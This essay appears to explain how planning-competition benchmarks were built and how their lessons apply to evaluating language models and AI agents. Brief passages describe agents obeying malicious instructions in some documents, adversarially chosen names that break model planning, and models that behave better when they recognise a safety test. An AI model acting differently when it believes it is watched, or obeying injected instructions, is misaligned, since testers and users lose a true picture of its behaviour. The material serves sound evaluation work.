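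Pochter, Zohar and Rosenschein (2011), in *Exploiting Problem Symmetries in State-Based Planners*, then brought symmetry pruning to planners that use A\*. The seventh Gripper instance has 16 balls and about 10.1 million states. With one of the best heuristics then known, the planner examined practically all of them and took 22 minutes. When pruning was added, it examined 561 and took 0.14 seconds. Pruning also raised the number of Gripper instances solved from seven to all 20. Those 13 

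additional instances were most of the 21 gained across all domains.

So most of the method's success came from Gripper, the domain that inspired it. Most of the other domains also have symmetry, but less of it. Sievers, Wehrle and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Case Study on Symmetry Handling in Cost-Optimal Planning*, found symmetry in 1,103 of 1,396 competition instances and in all but three of 44 domains.

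The benchmarks also shaped the heuristics. Howe and Dahlman report that the developers of Fast Forward, which first competed in 2000, wrote that a specific set of benchmark domains had motivated their work, and that they designed its heuristic to suit those domains. The heuristic uses a simplified problem in which actions never make any fact false. In this version of Gripper, a gripper remains free after picking up a ball, so the robot can pick up 20 balls, cross once and drop them all in 41 actions, compared with 59 in the real problem. Planners of this type use such counts as estimates of the work remaining and look for states with ever lower estimates.

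These planners have difficulty at a local minimum, a point in the search where every route to a lower estimate first passes through higher ones. Hoffmann had examined 30 common domains and proved that 13 of them, including Gripper and Logistics, have no local minima if the planner calculates this estimate exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that similarities between the traditional domains explain much of these planners' strong performance. They add that the planners may still be useful, but good results in such domains are weak evidence about domains full of local minima and dead ends. For the 2004 competition, they deliberately chose domains with less familiar structures. In that year's new probabilistic track, however, the domains allowed a planner that ignored probability to win.

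### Do planners do better on their developers' own domains?

Howe and Dahlman asked the developers of nine planners which domains they had used during development, then compared each planner's results on those domains with its results on all the others. Eight of the nine did significantly better on their own development domains. Not counting instances on which it ran out of time, one planner solved 113 of 133 (85%) from its development domains but only 328 of 1,248 others (26%). For another, the figures were 40% and 17%. The ninth planner solved all 30 of its development instances and 97% of the rest, so it had little room to show a difference.

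Howe and Dahlman concluded that developers had tailored their planners to particular kinds of problem, intentionally or not. Another possible explanation is that developers like to begin with easy domains, on which any planner would do well. The comparison did not separate the two explanations, but one could do so by checking whether planners developed without a given domain do equally well on it. The developers' lists were also short and probably incomplete, so the "other" domains may have included some that the developers had used. In that case, the true effect of tuning would be larger than the measured one.

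### How stable is a ranking based on seven domains?

The 2023 classical track used domains that entrants had not seen while building their planners, which avoids much of this bias. But with only seven domains, luck in choosing them can still affect the ranking. Howe and Dahlman's other experiment gives an idea of how much. They drew a random set of domains from a pool of about 60, ranked 13 planners by the number of instances they solved, and repeated this ten times for each set size. If the choice of domains made no difference, the same planner in each of the 78 possible pairs would rank higher every time.

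| Domains in each set | Pairs in which one planner led all ten times | Pairs in which neither led more than seven times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 (27%) | 29 (37%) |
| 10 | 20 (26%) | 30 (38%) |
| 20 | 40 (51%) | 19 (24%) |
| 30 | 44 (56%) | 17 (22%) |

Seven domains fall between the first two rows, where only about a quarter of the pairs had a fixed order, meaning that the same planner led in all ten draws. The other comparisons still have some value, because this test is strict. A planner that leads in 90% of all possible draws has only a 35% chance of leading in all ten.

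The figures don't transfer exactly to 2023 either. Howe and Dahlman's domains differed greatly in their number of instances, so one big domain could decide a ranking. In 2023 every domain counted equally, which should make the ranking steadier. But the bottom row probably makes large sets look too reliable, because two random halves of the same pool share about half their domains.

A ranking based on seven domains can show that one planner is much better than another, but it is poor evidence for the order of planners that finish close together. In 2023, the Rubik's Cube domain alone made the difference between second and fifth place for one optimal planner. If the organisers had picked a different puzzle, readers might have drawn a different conclusion about that planner's methods.

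### Choosing instances

A domain's theoretical difficulty does not determine how hard its instances are for planners. The shortest plan in Airport can be exponentially long, but only when traffic is far denser than at real airports, and planners performed well on typical instances. An efficient algorithm can find optimal plans in PSR, yet that domain tended to be much harder for planners.

Organisers need instances of the right difficulty. If planners are scored only on coverage, the number of instances they solve, then an instance that all of them solve or none of them solves doesn't help to tell them apart. In the first round of the 1998 competition, no planner solved 52 of the 140 instances. Later it became common for instances to be too easy, as planners improved and researchers kept using the old ones. *Automatic Configuration of Benchmark Sets for Classical Planning*, by Torralba, Seipp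 and Sievers, reports that the accumulated collection also contains duplicates, unsolvable instances and modelling errors.

Vallati and Vaquero (2015), in *Towards a Protocol for Benchmark Selection in IPC*, describe how organisers tried to make the selection more systematic. For new domains in 2011, they ran leading planners for up to 300 seconds on trial instances. By trial and error, they looked for generator settings that produced a range from instances solvable in tens of seconds to instances that no planner could solve in that time. In 2014, they used the entrants themselves:

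1. Generate 30 to 50 instances in each domain.
2. Hide the planners' names and run all of them.
3. Order the instances by how many planners solved them.
4. Remove those on which almost all planners performed alike and those that none solved, and keep 20. If too few useful ones remain, choose new sizes and start again.

This procedure assumes that roughly the same instances are hard for different planners. Long and Fox tested this assumption in *The International Planning Competition Series and Empirical Evaluation of AI Planning Systems*, using data from 2002. They ranked instances by each planner's solution times and found significant agreement between the rankings within most domains. The exceptions all involved numeric problems, which were new to the competition that year.

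Vallati and Vaquero warn that using entrants to pick the test may also fit the instances too closely to the competitors and neglect the wider state of the art. If most entrants are variants of one method, for example, the selection will mainly reflect what that method finds easy or hard. The contest for programs that solve logical formulas reduces this risk by rating its application problems with five solvers from an earlier contest and taking no more than 10% of its instances from any one source. Vallati and Vaquero point out that planning had no comparable procedure for choosing the domains, as opposed to the instances within them.

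### Automatic scaling of difficulty

In *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (2021), Torralba, Seipp and Sievers present Autoscale, a program that searches for generator settings that make difficulty rise smoothly. They begin with an example of what badly scaled instances can do. It compares the coverage of three planners in four domains, first on the old competition instances and then on new ones:

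| Domain | Old: LAMA | Old: Dual-BFWS | Old: OLCFF | New: LAMA | New: Dual-BFWS | New: OLCFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| Driverlog | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Rovers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| Snake | 20-instance set: 5 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Total | 70 | 80 | 77 | 68 | 66 | 85 |

Dual-BFWS ranks first of the three planners on the old instances but last on the new ones. Its lead on the old instances comes entirely from Snake, because all three planners solve every old instance in the other domains. These results show that easy instances can hide large differences between planners, though four domains are too few to support general conclusions about these three.

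Big jumps in difficulty between instances can also hide differences between planners. Suppose planner B is always twice as fast as planner A, the time limit is 300 seconds, and each instance takes three times as long as the one before. If A solves its last instance in 250 seconds, the next would take A 750 seconds and B 375. Both would time out, so they get the same coverage. Autoscale therefore looks for sequences in which the solution time grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at each step.

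Torralba and colleagues also try to limit the influence of the planners used for selection. For each instance, Autoscale considers only the fastest planner's time, so adding slower variants of that planner changes nothing. They use one simple planner as a baseline to make sure that some instances are easy. Autoscale selects generator settings rather than individual instances, and the final instances are generated with new random numbers. The domain's author can rule out unrealistic settings, such as cocktails with over 100 ingredients.

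To test the method, Autoscale generated instances using only planners available by 2014, and planners from 2018 were then run on them. When planners only had to find some plan, all eight 2018 planners solved every old instance in eight of the 26 domains. The new instances revealed differences between the planners in seven of those eight domains. The benefit was smaller for optimal planning, where the new instances separated more pairs of planners than the old ones in 12 domains and fewer in nine.

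Organisers now think about difficulty earlier. The 2026 Epistemic Planning track's *Call for Domains* asked contributors to consider how easily their problems could scale. For the 2023 learning track, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas provided about 99 easy training instances per domain and tested systems on 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard ones (*IPC 2023*). A system that had only learned to solve small problems would do worse as the instances grew.

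### What benchmarks for AI agents cover

Software dominates agent benchmarks roughly as transport dominated the 1998 competition, where five of the seven domains were variants of it. Public code repositories supply plenty of tasks, and unit tests make them easy to grade. Even within one benchmark, the tasks can be concentrated in a single project. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from 12 projects, but 231 come from the web framework Django. An agent that handles Django code well has a large advantage, much as a planner built for deliveries would have had in 1998.

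Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About a quarter of the benchmarks relied on tasks that were convenient to obtain, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The paper gives the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Because of that rule, the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a similar hidden regularity in the planning domains without local minima.

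The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), resembles the application-based domains of 2004. It gives agents real freelance projects that people had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and animation. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Like the 2004 organisers, the index's developers left out parts of the real work that were hard to test, including jobs that require talking with the client or working in a team.

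The 2014 selection procedure would have excluded nearly all of these projects in 2025 as too hard. Excluding them would have been sensible for ranking the agents available at the time, but people also use agent evaluations to find out what agents can do at all, and a task that no agent can do is informative for that purpose. Because the hard projects stayed in, the index could show the later rise.

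Testers of agents should be especially careful about keeping only tasks that a current model fails. Suppose models X and Y each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and their successes are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the tasks that X failed, X's recorded score on them is zero and Y's is about 50%, although the two are equally capable. Autoscale's approach offers a partial remedy, which is to use model results to choose the type and size of task and then write new tasks of that kind.

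### How many families of tasks are enough?

For a claim about general ability, the number of task families matters more than the number of tasks. Suppose agent A's average lead over agent B varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a tester draws the families at random, the 95% margin of error on A's overall lead is about 1.96 × 20/√*k* points, where *k* is the number of families. The margin is about 15 points with 7 families, 7 points with 30 families, and 5 points with 60 families. Adding thousands of tasks to the same 7 families would not reduce this margin, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of families.

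Even 60 families would not justify a claim about all work. Howe and Dahlman recommend choosing domains at random for general comparisons, but a random sample from a pool of mostly delivery domains will still be mostly delivery domains. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks people might give an agent. But a tester can say which population the tasks come from, such as freelance projects or bugs in Python code, and limit the claim to that population. Closely related families should count as one, or nearly so.

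A safety evaluation may have good reason to use unrepresentative tasks. Most office requests give an agent no opportunity to do serious damage, so a representative sample of a thousand might contain none in which it could delete the only backup. The tester has to construct such situations. The 2004 organisers did something similar in one version of UMTS by adding an action that made a necessary fact true in one step but made another fact the plan needed permanently false. UMTS was normally trivial for planners that did not require optimal plans, but one of them, CRIKEY, had serious trouble with this version.

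Deliberate attacks are another reason to look beyond the average. If an agent ignores malicious instructions in 49 types of document but obeys them in one, an attacker can use that one. The tester should therefore search for the type on which the agent does worst and report that result separately.

An agent's failure rate in ordinary use depends on both its failure rate in such a test and how often comparable situations arise. If an agent deletes the backup in 5% of constructed situations, and a comparable situation arises once in 10,000 real tasks, the expected rate is five deletions per million tasks. The test measures only the 5%, so the frequency of comparable situations has to come from records of how people use the agent.

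## Do hidden test domains prevent tuning to the test?

Eight of the nine planners in Howe and Dahlman's study did better on the domains their developers had worked with. Organisers can make such tuning harder by keeping the test secret until the programs are finished, though how much this helps depends on what they hide.

### Four degrees of secrecy

| What developers know in advance | IPC example | Tuning that can still help |
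|---|---|---|
| The instances | Three of the five instances per domain in the 2023 probabilistic track | Stored answers, or settings fitted to those instances |
| The domain, but not the instances | Blocksworld and Boxworld in the 2004 probabilistic track | A recipe for the domain |
| The domain, but under other names | Mystery, 1998 | The same recipe, if the program recognises the domain's structure |
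| Neither domain nor instances | The 2023 classical track | Methods that suit the kind of domain organisers tend to choose |

In the 2023 probabilistic track, Taitler and colleagues published three instances of each domain and gave the teams a week to tune their programs. They then tested the programs on those three and on two new ones of intermediate difficulty. Across the eight domains, the teams had already seen 24 of the 40 test instances. Only one team's program completed the final, and the published results don't separate the familiar instances from the new ones, so we can't tell from them how much the week of tuning helped.

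*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes how the organisers of the 2004 track released problem generators for Blocksworld, in which a robot hand restacks blocks, and Boxworld, in which trucks and planes deliver boxes. Teams could practise on as many instances as they liked. A simple method for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. If no block slips, this takes at most four actions per block. A team could write this method into its program, so the organisers judged domain-specific entries in a separate category.

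The 1998 organisers disguised a delivery problem as a domain called Mystery, in which cargo became "pains", vehicles became "pleasures" and places became "foods". With meaningless names, Gripper's pick action might look like this:

```
(:action zorp
  :parameters (?b - k7 ?r - m2 ?g - x9)
  :precondition (and (vath ?b ?r) (quil ?r) (drim ?g))
  :effect (and (sneb ?b ?g)
               (not (vath ?b ?r)) (not (drim ?g))))
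```

Disguising the names in a domain doesn't affect an ordinary planner, which never uses their meaning. The disguise hides the domain only from people and code that looks for familiar names. A program could still recognise the domain by its structure, for example from an action that needs three facts and removes two of them.

The 2023 classical track hid both domains and instances, but three of its seven domains came from contests in another field, answer set programming. Versions of these three were already public, though they were new to planning competitions. The hierarchical track of the same year hid much less, since 28 of its 32 domains came from the 2020 edition.

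Testing on new instances and testing on new domains can give very different results. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on planning problems. The model did well on new instances from its training domains but produced no valid plans for 500 instances from two other competition domains. Most of its actions there were well formed and possible, but it went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. A test on new instances from the training domains alone would have missed this failure. The experiment covered only one small model and two unseen domains, so it can't show how common such failures are.

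### Freezing the code

Teams in the classical track submitted their planners before they learned the domains. The organisers then ran the planners on their own machines, so nobody could adapt a planner after seeing the final test.

The drawback of hidden domains is that a trivial bug can ruin a good planner's result. The 2023 organisers therefore let teams see test results on some competition instances and propose corrections, which the organisers then checked for tuning. A reviewer can easily spot code that treats Rubik's Cube as a special case, but will find it harder to object to a general improvement that a team thought of only because its planner had failed on that domain. Organisers can reveal less by looking for faults themselves, as the hierarchical track's organisers did when they searched the test runs for anomalies and notified the teams. Neither method catches every bug, and one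 left the classical entry Hapori Greedy with zero points in two subtracks.

Comparing newer planners with LAMA, which won in 2011, gives some indication of how much hidden domains matter. In Lequen and colleagues' rerun on domains from before 2019, the best 2023 planner solved 22% more instances than the 2011 version of LAMA. When the 2023 organisers ran LAMA as a baseline on their seven new domains, the satisficing winner scored less than 5% more than LAMA (71.9 points to 68.8), and no entrant beat LAMA in the agile subtrack.

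One would expect this pattern if developers had partly fitted their planners to the published domains since 2011. But the comparison can't show how much of the progress was due to tuning, because the rerun counted solved instances while the 2023 score also depended on plan cost, and many newer planners had trouble with the language features in the new domains.

### The learning track

In the learning track, a system may study a domain before the test, so the organisers have to make sure that the program, rather than a person, does the learning. In 2008, 2011 and 2014, they gave participants the domains, example instances and generators. Participants ran the learning phase on their own machines and submitted the learned knowledge with a planner that used it. The organisers could not observe the learning phase, so a person might have chosen among several runs or adjusted the program after a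 poor one. The test instances were also usually about as hard as the training instances, so a system could succeed without learning anything that carried over to larger problems.

In 2014, the organisers tried to isolate the effect of learning by awarding a prize to the system whose plans improved most when it used its learned knowledge. The 2023 organisers dropped this comparison because many systems have no obvious version without learning, and a participant could deliberately or accidentally submit a weak one.

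Instead, they automated the learning phase. Each team submitted a learner, which had 24 hours and 32 GiB of memory to study about 100 easy instances per domain with no human help. Its output went to a planner, which then faced 90 new instances of mixed difficulty. The quality score could reach 900 points over ten domains:

| System | Learned from the training instances? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward Stone Soup (baseline) | No | 574.1 |
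| LAMA (baseline) | No | 517.6 |
| GOFAI (winner) | Yes | 508.5 |
| HUZAR (runner-up) | Yes | 467.0 |
| SMAC, from the 2014 track (baseline) | Yes | 445.7 |
| Vanir | Yes | 342.6 |
| Muninn | Yes | 226.3 |
| ASNets | Yes | 29.1 |

The sixth entrant, NPGP, failed to learn anything usable in any domain. GOFAI learns which actions are likely to belong in a plan. It did better than the 2014 system but worse than the two baselines that skipped the learning phase. Without those baselines, readers would have seen progress in learning but not that an ordinary planner was still the better choice for these problems.

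General methods may explain only part of the baselines' advantage. All ten domains came from earlier competitions, so the developers of LAMA and Stone Soup had been able to test their planners on them for years. People couldn't intervene in the competitors' learning during the automated phase, but the baselines could already include tuning for these domains. Muninn was also at a disadvantage because it was built for graphics processors but ran on ordinary ones, which its team agreed to after no other team asked for the special hardware.

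### What a language model may have read

A classical planner has only the domain knowledge its developers built in, whereas a language model is trained on much of the public internet, which includes the competition's domains, instances and many solutions. This makes contamination possible even if nobody meant to tune the model to the test. Katz and colleagues cite a study that found frontier models had memorised PDDL domains. They also warn about benchmarks collected from websites, such as sets of arithmetic puzzles and small crosswords, because the answers may have been in the training data.

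Newly generated problems can duplicate existing ones. Suppose a Blocksworld problem has three blocks and its goal specifies the complete arrangement. The blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, so there are 169 combinations of start and goal. Many of these differ only in how the blocks are named, which leaves 29 distinct problems. If a researcher generates 1,000 such problems and splits them at random into training and test sets, almost every test problem will also be in the training set, though perhaps with the blocks renamed.

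Some researchers avoid this by training on small problems and testing on larger ones, but Katz and colleagues point out that the larger problems may not be much harder. If a test problem has 20 blocks but its plan has at most ten actions, the planner can move only five blocks, because each move takes two actions. The other blocks add little difficulty.

New instances also don't stop a model from using a memorised method. A model that has read how to solve Blocksworld can apply the two-stage method to any number of blocks. This is a real ability, but it is weak evidence that the model could plan in a domain nobody has written about.

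### Language models on competition domains

*PlanBench*, which Valmeekam and colleagues released in 2023, was an early and widely used test of planning by language models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. It also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the problems by replacing the names with misleading English words. Early models were unreliable on the plain version and failed almost completely on the disguised one. Critics concluded that the models were matching familiar text rather than planning.

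That no longer holds for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight domains from the 2023 learning track and generated 45 new instances of each, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per instance and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners ran under the competition's usual limits. The researchers then repeated the test with every action, fact and object renamed to a random string.

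The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, with Scorpion Maidu, which won the 2023 satisficing track. The last column gives the result of reading Gemini's reasoning on the disguised instances.

| Domain (45 instances each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini, normal names | Gemini, random names | Gemini recognised the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
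| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

Gemini solved 11 more instances than Scorpion Maidu with normal names and three fewer with random ones. Each led in four domains with normal names, so a different choice of domains could easily have reversed their ranking. Gemini's biggest leads were in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and it fell furthest behind in Rovers.

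The other models lost more when the names changed. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 233 solved instances to 203, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 solved 20 instances with normal names and none with random ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none with either. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date.

The disguise did not always hide the domain. Gemini regularly worked out that a grid of objects to be pushed was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Under random names, the number of instances it solved fell by seven both in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and in the other four, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained its success, the total would probably have fallen less in the domains it recognised. Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that recall can't explain the whole result. Gemini had only one attempt per instance, however, so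 chance could have hidden a modest advantage from recognition. In Transport, for example, it solved four more instances under random names than under the original ones.

### Do meaningless names make the test unfair?

Katz and colleagues object that disguised domains may not test language models reliably. Meaningless or misleading names can confuse a model that can plan, so a low score may reflect difficulty in reading the problem. They recommend generating new instances with ordinary names instead, and note that generators exist for more than 60 domains.

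Several experiments show that names alone can have a large effect on how well language models plan. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names of the facts in Blocksworld while leaving every possible plan unchanged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

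The kind of name used in a disguise also matters. *EvoPlan* (2026), which introduces a planning system built on language models, tests misleading English words and gibberish separately. Misleading words were the hardest version for Qwen3-32B, which reasoned longer and needed a larger reasoning budget to do well. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B typically used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) to solve a disguised Blocksworld problem, substantially more than for the normal version. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned longer in Corrêa and colleagues' disguised domains and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Part of the drop in performance on disguised domains may therefore come from limits on reasoning length.

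Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, went further and trained a small language model to invent names that make planning fail. It proposed several vocabularies at a time, a target model tried to plan with each, and the small model was rewarded when the target failed. The resulting names could reduce planning success by more than 70%. The target models reasoned worse under these names even though they showed some ability to understand the disguised domains, so trouble reading the problem may not explain the whole drop.

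New domains make solutions harder to recall without disguising the names of things. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) adds new domains to familiar ones such as Blocksworld and Gripper, and describes its tasks in everyday language. A new domain with sensible names is closer to ordinary use than one that replaces names with unrelated words. The model can use common sense about delivery vans, for example, but it can't have memorised the solution.

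A high score on a disguised domain shows that the model doesn't need familiar names, but a low score is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model can't plan, that the names confused it, or that it ran out of tokens. Testers should therefore report scores on the normal version too, and try a larger token budget before concluding that the model can't plan.

### Private, regenerated and renewed tests

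The competition's main protection is hard to copy for commercial AI models. IPC teams sent their code to the organisers, so the problems never left the organisers' machines before the final. Companies rarely hand over their models, so the tester usually sends the tasks to the company's servers, and a private test set is no longer entirely private after the first run. The tester can ask the company to agree not to store the tasks or train on them, but can't easily check that it complies. Running the model on isolated machines would be closer to the IPC, and testers can already do this with models whose weights are public.

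Generating new instances for each run limits the damage from a leak. But if the generator is public, developers can train on unlimited output from it, just as the 2004 teams could practise on Blocksworld. New instances may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, so a tester should check this before treating a change in scores as a change in ability.

Regularly writing new tasks protects against more, including memorised recipes, but it takes a lot of work. The classical track had seven new domains in 2023, five years after its previous edition. Scores on new tasks also can't be compared with earlier scores unless somebody runs an old system on the new tasks. The IPC keeps the planners' code, so it could use LAMA as a baseline twelve years after its win. A company may withdraw an old model, and then nobody can run it.

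For safety tests, a leak has an additional cost, since a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

### How repeated submissions wear out a hidden test

A test can lose its value even if nobody sees its tasks, because the scores reveal information about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and developers are told exactly how many they got right. A developer can submit one set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 submissions, the developer knows every answer.

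Selective publication takes no such effort. Suppose a company makes 27 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests all of them on 100 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of five points. The best of the 27 will score about 60% on average if their errors are independent, and less if they tend to fail on the same tasks. If the company publishes only a best score of 60%, its model will appear ten points better than it is. With 400 tasks and independent errors, the best score would still be about five points too high.

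The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Companies could choose which scores to make public. They also received data from the comparisons, and the paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. A company could use that data to train later models on the kinds of questions Arena users ask.

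IPC teams can also enter several versions of a planner. But the organisers publish the results of weak entries along with strong ones, so readers can see how many versions a winning team entered. Teams also had no final scores to tune against until the competition was over. Organisers of an agent benchmark that stays open all year can't withhold scores that long, but they can limit each developer's submissions, publish every score, and reserve a second set of tasks for occasional checks.

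### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check hidden tasks for mistakes. An early version of AutoPlanBench, which translates PDDL domains into English, turned "get-pop", an action for fetching a soda, into "get population of an object". Katz and colleagues could point this out because the benchmark is public. If it had been private, a model might have failed the task for years, and readers would have attributed the failures to poor planning.

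The IPC limits this drawback by keeping its domains secret only temporarily. Once the organisers had published the 2023 problems and planners, anyone could look for errors or repeat the runs. The next edition would need new domains anyway. With a permanently private benchmark, readers have to trust both the tasks and the grader. Its owner can reduce the need for trust by letting independent reviewers inspect the test in confidence and by publishing retired tasks.

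Published tasks can also help measure contamination. Suppose a model solves 80% of last year's published tasks but only 65% of this year's hidden ones. The hidden tasks might simply be harder, so the tester also runs an older model whose training ended before any of the tasks were public. If that model solves 50% of each set, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and contamination is a likely explanation for the newer model's 15-point gap.

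## What do time and memory limits measure?

Many planners never report failure, because proving that a problem has no solution usually means examining every state the planner can reach. Gripper with 20 balls has about 243 million reachable states. Organisers therefore set a fixed limit for each run and record the instance as unsolved if the planner has not found a plan by then. The same planner might have solved it with a longer limit or a faster machine.

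To check whether their 30-minute limit had been fair, Howe and Dahlman looked at how long each of their 13 planners took on the problems it solved. Median times ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 seconds across planners. Mean times were higher, from 18 to 115 seconds, because a few solutions took very long. Ten planners found at least one solution after more than 15 minutes, but this was so rare that any limit above 15 minutes would have left the results almost unchanged.

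One planner timed out on 228 of the 504 problems that Howe and Dahlman used to compare computers. The time limit therefore determined almost half of that planner's results, even though the limit's exact length hardly mattered.

### Why another 15 minutes made so little difference

The likely reason is that search time grows quickly with problem size. Suppose a planner takes 15 minutes to examine all the states of Gripper with 20 balls. A 21st ball raises the number of states to about 533 million, so the planner would need 33 minutes and would still not finish if the limit were doubled to 30. The problem sets of the time also had large gaps in difficulty, so many problems were either easy for a planner or much too hard. The limit should matter somewhat more for instances whose difficulty rises in small steps, like those Autoscale produces.

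The finding also concerns only whether a planner finds any plan. Some planners keep looking for better plans after the first, so they can improve their scores until time runs out. GOFAI, which won the 2023 learning track, did this, while the runner-up, HUZAR, stopped at its first plan.

AI agents may benefit from extra time for other reasons. Each step can give an agent new information, as when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else. Long tasks also often consist of stages whose times add up, so an agent that has not finished after an hour may be halfway through. Each extra ball in a planning problem, by contrast, multiplies the work of an exhaustive search.

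### The computer is part of the limit

A time limit means little without a description of the computer. Howe and Dahlman ran the same 504 problems on two Sun workstations, one with a 440 MHz processor and 256 MB of memory, the other with 170 MHz and 128 MB. The slower machine took longer on most problems, but each planner solved at most 5% fewer problems on it, and one solved one more. This fits the earlier result, because if planners rarely succeed just before the limit, few of their solutions will miss it on a slower machine.

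Some planners written in Lisp were about 0.3 seconds faster on the slower machine for some problems. Howe and Dahlman suspected that these planners had to load software over the network, and that on small problems the network delay outweighed the planning time. If so, scoring planners on such small differences in speed would partly have measured the network delay.

Memory could matter more than this experiment suggests, because both machines had little of it. Some entrants in the 2000 competition had asked for 1 GB. Planners can save time by using memory to store intermediate results. A planner that had to store every state of Gripper with 20 balls, at 50 bytes each, would need about 12 GB, but the 2023 limit was 8 GiB. If it examined a million states a second, it would run out of memory in just under three minutes, with 27 minutes of the time limit left. A planner that stored less and recalculated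 more might be slower on every small instance but solve this one.

### How limits choose the winning method

DecStar won the 2023 agile subtrack, which had a five-minute limit, but came eighth among the entrants in the satisficing subtrack, which had a 30-minute limit. Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing subtrack but came fifth in the agile one. The subtracks also used different scoring, and teams could configure their planners differently for each. Still, either ranking alone would have misled a reader choosing a planner for the other purpose.

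Hardware rules can have a similar effect. Muninn, the 2023 learner built for graphics processors, uses a neural network to judge how promising each state is. Graphics processors can evaluate many states at once, but the rules required Muninn to run on an ordinary processor, where it could probably examine far fewer states in the same time. Taitler and colleagues point out that it still scored higher than any other competitor in one domain, Spanner. Nobody ran it on both kinds of hardware in the competition, so we can't tell from the results how much of its low total was due to the processor.

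In the probabilistic track, each program had an hour to tune itself and then four minutes for each of 50 trials on an instance. The winner, DiSProD, predicts how uncertainty spreads from one step to the next and gradually adjusts its planned actions to raise the expected reward. Its team entered a faster variant to fit the four minutes, so the competition did not test the slower one.

Organisers can't simply avoid the problem by allowing more time. Even at four minutes per trial, one program could need up to 260 minutes per instance, or about 173 hours for all 40 instances.

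### What to limit when testing agents

Testers of AI agents can limit wall-clock time, steps, tokens, money or the number of attempts. The choice matters because agents use these resources in different proportions.

Wall-clock time depends heavily on the servers that run the model. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, does not report exact running times in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because they vary greatly with the provider and the agent's set-up. Two testers could run the same model with the same time limit and get different success rates because one used a busier provider.

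A limit on steps avoids this, but an agent can put twenty commands into one script and run it in one step. A limit on tokens also covers the text of the script. But the same text can take more tokens in one model than in another, and some models cost much more per token.

Users often care most about money, but the cost of a run is easy to misjudge. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate that a hacking attempt using 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cost $12,500. The article points out that this estimate prices every token at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes, while text the model reads costs $25 per million. An agent usually reads far more than it writes because it rereads much of its history at each step. The article also reports an official figure of roughly $85 for a run of the same length with a model from Anthropic's Opus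 4 series. Because prices change, a tester who sets a limit in dollars should publish the token counts too.

Allowing more attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the first agent leads by 50% to 30%. With five, the second solves about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), while the first still solves 50%.

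Real agents fall between these extremes. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further attempts would help mainly with the mixed third, and only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. An intruder knows at once whether they have broken into a network, but a user with five different research summaries may not know which is right.

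### How success grows with the budget

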